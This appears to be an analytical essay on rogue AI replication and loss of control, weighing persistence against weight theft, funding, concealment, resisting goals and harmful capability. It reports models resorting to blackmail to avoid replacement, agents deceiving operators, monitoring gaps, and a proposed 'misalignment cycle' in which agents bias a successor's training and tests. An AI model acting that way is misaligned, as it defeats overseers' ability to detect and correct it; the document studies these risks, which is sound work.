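One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that defenders should not use a measure unless they are fairly sure it will eliminate every replicator in its niche. He compares partial removal to an incomplete course of antibiotics, which kills the weakest bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. His rule seems too strict. In the earlier example, removing 10% of devices a day would leave 43,000 infected after a month instead of a million, and a smaller population has fewer chances to produce a resistant copy. The argument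 also depends on copies varying and passing on their differences, which may barely happen while there are only a few copies. The risk of resistance is a better reason to combine several different measures than to wait for a perfect one.

Some readers of the post see advantages in meeting weak replicators first, because these would warn the public and give defenders practice. The Hugging Face incident arguably did both, but other people bore the harm. Leaving defences weak to get a clearer warning would also be a mistake. Another reader points out that people would take the warning less seriously if they learned that someone could have prevented the incident and chose not to.

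## Could another step be the decisive one?

A replicator spread over a million television boxes would be very hard to remove but too weak to outwit anyone, so surviving removal can't be the only thing that makes an escape dangerous. Writers on AI risk have proposed at least five other candidates for the decisive step: stealing the weights, obtaining money and computing power, staying unnoticed, having goals that make a system resist, and having the power to do serious harm. We can test each of these, and persistence too, by asking whether the incident would stay contained if that factor alone were missing.

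### Stealing the weights

A developer can't recall a copy of its model the way it can cancel a stolen password or rebuild a damaged server. The copy doesn't wear out, and its holder can duplicate it and experiment on it in private for years. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists unauthorised copying, by a rogue person or a rogue AI, among the threats from models that companies use internally. Adversaries who obtained the weights could train away the model's safety measures.

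Weights are also easier to guard than most things because the files are very large and few people need access to them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI both required two people to approve access to weights as of May 2026.

Someone who stresses persistence can reply that a stolen file does nothing until it runs, and that keeping it running against opposition is the same persistence problem. The stolen model also loses some of its value as newer ones overtake it. Many systems wouldn't need the theft at all. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on a model that anyone can download, and an agent made of a few text files can spread while the weights stay with the company that hosts them. For the strongest private models, though, the only way out is theft or a leak, which nobody can reverse.

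### Paying for survival

A running model uses hardware and electricity every hour, so it must either earn money or steal. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone AI could not earn enough to cover its costs, because in a market already full of AI labour, any firm can start a new AI worker for less than the lone AI spends to keep running. Crime would not solve this problem either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies can run criminal models of their own with many of the same advantages.

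A little evidence supports this. In a test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. If a processor rents for two dollars an hour, $5,000 would run a model that needs 64 of them for about 39 hours, so a model that earned nothing would have run out of money before the test ended. Stronger models have come out since, and they may do better.

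The economic argument depends on the AI paying for what it uses. A worm on stolen machines pays no rent, because the owners pay for the machines and their defence, so it doesn't have to beat legitimate firms in the labour market. Expensive processors are harder to steal unnoticed, so lack of money limits how large a rogue model can be and how many copies it can run, but it doesn't rule out a small population on neglected hardware.

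### Staying unnoticed

In July, OpenAI took longer to notice its agents and decide to act than to stop them. An AI that nobody suspects may never have to survive a shutdown. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes scheming models as a new kind of insider threat, because they appear to help while covertly working against the people they serve. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

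*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), also from Apollo, gives reasons to think that detection is getting harder. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. People also see very little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

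But detecting a system doesn't always lead to its removal. Defenders knew about Conficker for years without getting rid of it, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. Concealment also limits what an agent can do, because the quieter it has to be, the less it can copy, buy or attack. Someone who thinks persistence is decisive could add that hiding is useful only because it gives the agent time, which makes it more a way of persisting than an alternative to it. That seems right for an intruder who wants to stay for a year, but not for one who only needs to go unnoticed for an afternoon.

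### Goals that make a system resist

A system that had every dangerous ability but no inclination to use them would stop when told to. Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. The models had only harmless business goals. Models from every developer still turned to malicious behaviour, including blackmail, in at least some cases when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

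Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence for eight properties that threat models associate with loss of control, using studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. They rated autonomous replication slightly lower, as "speculative", because the only two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The replication tests of 2026 have since added much more to the evidence that models can replicate than to the evidence that they might have a motive to survive.

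But a person can supply the motive. Agents can also do a lot of damage without trying to preserve themselves, as OpenAI's did when some of them gave up their own runs to learn about a scorer. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that calls for compulsory outside testing, summarises 44 incidents METR documented in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. METR did not conclude that the agents had coherent long-term goals. The agents were mostly trying to finish a hard task, or to appear to have finished it. Such motives are enough to start an incident but not to explain years of resistance.

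### The power to do serious harm

Surviving matters little if a system can't do harm in the time it gains. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* focuses on AI well beyond the models of its day but short of superintelligence, and argues that sabotage is one of the main dangers at that level. A saboteur needs access and skill at the right moment, but it doesn't need to survive afterwards.

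The 2017 worm WannaCry exploited a single vulnerability to disrupt critical infrastructure in 150 countries, according to CleverHans, the website of the Toronto-led worm study's team. Defenders could stop it fairly easily by patching the flaw, but patching didn't help organisations that had already lost their data.

People who stress persistence have two good answers. The first is that WannaCry was a disaster from which people recovered, whereas loss of control means that they can't regain control. An explosion at a chemical plant can kill thousands of people without anyone losing control for longer than a day. The second is that a weak system can become powerful over time, for example by switching to a better model that has since been published. But the first answer holds only if people can recover from the harm. If a brief attack killed enough people or disabled enough infrastructure, they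 might not recover even though the attacker had stopped.

### Why METR put general autonomy first

METR described rogue replication as a threat model in 2024, but gave a dedicated threshold for it lower priority than tests of general autonomy. There is a good case for that order. Nearly every route to serious harm, including those that involve no copying, requires an agent to work for a long time without help. Evaluators can therefore learn something about sabotage, cybercrime and automated AI research, as well as replication, from a test of general autonomy. They would learn less about those other risks from a replication test, and a model might fail it for an uninteresting reason, such as being unable to open a bank account.

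Some AI safety researchers go further and consider replication overrated as a threat. They argue that a rogue population of AIs would have to operate on the margins of society and constantly evade attempts to shut it down. To stay dangerous, it would also have to keep pace with AI companies that have far more hardware. If a company has 500,000 processors and the rogue system has 500, a training run that takes the company three months would take the rogue system 250 years by the same method. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned, access to sensitive work. On this view, the ability to replicate is more useful as a warning threshold than as a description of how a disaster would happen. Kinniment and colleagues used it in much the same way in 2023.

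Researchers who think the field neglects replication accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. They argue that a replicator can be permanent without winning a race, because it can spread again as long as it survives in one place, and nobody can withdraw a capable model's weights once they are public. Selection among the copies could make self-preserving behaviour common without anyone intending it. The copies might also steal the companies' advances instead of repeating the research themselves.

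Their most important argument is that if governments made companies stop developing more powerful AI, a rogue population would not stop, and the 250 years would start to matter. The usual response is that a world able to enforce such a pause could also keep rogue systems off nearly all suitable hardware. That would be harder, because it means reaching whoever is hiding, while a pause only has to bind a small number of large companies with known addresses. Even a slow rogue population could make leaders less willing to pause for long.

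So the dispute depends partly on how fast the companies are improving their models. While progress is fast, escaped copies fall behind, and the models inside the companies deserve more attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* focused on those models.

### Doing the damage from inside

A rogue deployment inside an AI company is the hardest case for the view that persistence is decisive. The hardware is already there, the company pays for it, and agents have legitimate reasons to use it.

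For the report, METR placed one of its researchers, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out what a hostile Claude could get away with. 80,000 Hours relays his estimate that a deeply misaligned model could start something but would be caught within days or at most weeks. By then it might have taken small steps to make later sabotage easier, but the company would find and reverse most of them.

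The estimate is this low mainly because doing anything meaningful takes many actions. If each action has a 98% chance of going unnoticed and the chances are independent, an agent has a 36% chance of getting through 50 actions unnoticed and less than a 2% chance of getting through 200. Investigators would also compare several kinds of records, and the agent's story would have to fit all of them. Agents did badly at this sort of problem, where they couldn't use trial and error. When METR gave Anthropic's best internal models a mixture of effective and ineffective strategies, the models could barely tell them apart.

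That judgement applies to the agents of February and March 2026 and to a company that is paying attention. Later events at OpenAI only partly support it, because agents that were not especially secretive were still active more than seven weeks after they first reached the internet.

A few days or weeks may also be enough. Pistillo and colleagues describe what they call a misalignment cycle. Agents that carry out AI research help train the next model, for instance by producing its training data or reward signals. If those agents are misaligned, they could make the successor misaligned too. They could also distort the tests meant to reveal this, so that the company deploys the successor with inadequate safeguards. The successor is more capable and helps build the model after it.

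In this scenario, no weights leave the company. The original agents don't have to survive a restart. The company may delete them on schedule after a week, and it then installs their replacement itself.

How likely this is depends on how much of the work companies delegate. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of execution, review and decision-making to AI agents "handoff". Execution is furthest along. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at a time, and AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the general direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Frontier companies expect to hand over the rest in 2027 or 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) compares the people who would then be in charge to a board of directors that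 oversees a company made up entirely of AIs and relies on AI-written explanations to know what is going on.

The misalignment cycle is a proposed mechanism, and nobody has observed a complete cycle. Passing on a specific disposition may be hard, because many agents and a lot of human-written data shape each model, and a saboteur's influence would have to outweigh theirs. A developer that kept older models and clean records could also go back to an earlier version, if it realised it needed to.

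In a sense, a disposition does survive here from one model to the next, and someone who thinks persistence is decisive might call this another form of it. But the disposition never has to survive an attempt at removal, because nobody makes one. Restarts, rebuilds and changed passwords would not fix the problem. If "persistence" covers a trait that a company unknowingly trains into its own product, the claim that persistence is decisive becomes easier to defend but much less useful to people deciding what to guard.

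### The same question in three scenarios

The result of the test from the beginning of this section depends on the circumstances. In the fast attack below, an agent on its developer's servers breaks into hospitals and power companies, destroys data and backups for six hours, and stops. In the slow spread, someone releases a small open-weight model that copies itself across household devices and can flood websites with traffic. In the hidden deployment, research agents spend two weeks biasing the training and testing of the next model, which the company then deploys.

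| If only this were missing | Would the fast attack stay contained? | Would the slow spread? | Would the hidden deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving removal | No, the damage comes first | Yes, the copies die out | Probably not, since the company installs the successor |
| Stealing weights | No, the agent never leaves | No, the weights are public | No, nothing leaves |
| Obtaining money or computing power | No, the developer supplies it | Yes, if it can't take over devices; money is irrelevant | No, the company supplies it |
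| Staying unnoticed | Mostly, if staff act within the hour | Probably not, as many owners would do nothing | Yes, if staff investigate and act |
| Goals that make it resist | No, nobody orders it to stop in time | No, it spreads because a person told it to | Mostly, unless a person directs the agents |
| Power to do serious harm | Yes | The harm stays small, but the copies remain | Yes, if the successors lack it too |

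In the slow spread, "surviving removal" means persisting through copies, because a replicator that reinfects devices as quickly as Mirai did doesn't need each copy to survive a restart.

The power to do harm comes closest to a yes in every column, partly for the trivial reason that serious harm requires it. It is also hard to withhold, because the skills that let an agent break into a hospital's network are much the same as those it needs to find the hospital's weaknesses before a criminal does.

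Staying unnoticed does nearly as well, although both answers in its favour depend on people acting once they notice. Weight theft does worst, partly because none of the chosen scenarios involves a leading private model running outside its developer's control. In that case, preventing the theft would contain the incident, while preventing the model from surviving restarts on a rented server might not.

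### When one ability stands in for another

A capable agent that lacked one ability would probably look for another way to get the same result, but the table is based on the assumption that it would carry on as before and fail at that point. OpenAI's agents needed no implant on 19 July because a stolen key let them back in. An agent can also steal hardware instead of paying for it, use a hosted model instead of stealing weights, or act on a human accomplice's motive if it has none of its own.

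Having many copies can even make up for a lack of skill. In a passage that Clark quotes, the Toronto-led team explains that when copies of its worm retried machines on which earlier copies had failed, each reasoned its way to a new approach.

This suggests that no single step is decisive. Suppose an intruder has three independent ways to keep access to a network: an implant that works 60% of the time, re-entry that works 50% of the time and a stolen password that works 40% of the time. The chance that at least one works is

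1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 88%

Removing the implant, the most reliable of the three ways, only reduces the chance to 70%. If the implant had been the only way, the chance would have fallen to zero.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite idea, that misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring are each indispensable. It scores each model on all three and multiplies the scores, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Across 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. For individual models in particular scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro although their capabilities were similar, a difference that Huang and colleagues attribute to evasion.

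The correlation is weaker support for multiplying than it looks, because Huang and colleagues counted a case as a failure only if the model both completed the harmful objective and evaded the monitor. This definition makes both capability and evasion necessary, whether or not a real incident would require both. In the fast attack, for example, an agent could be detected and still do its damage if nobody responded in time.

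The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different levels. Huang and colleagues average several narrower traits within each of their three broad factors and multiply only the factors, so a model that is poor at deception can make up for it by being good at persuasion. Similarly, a rogue system needs something to run on, a reason to act (its own or somebody else's) and enough time to finish before people stop it. It needs all three, but it can usually get each in several ways.

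Persistence is one way of getting enough time. Concealment and speed are others, so the fast attack and the hidden deployment can succeed without persistence. But these substitutes are rarely as good. An agent that has lost its implant must break in again, and every new break-in gives someone another chance to notice.
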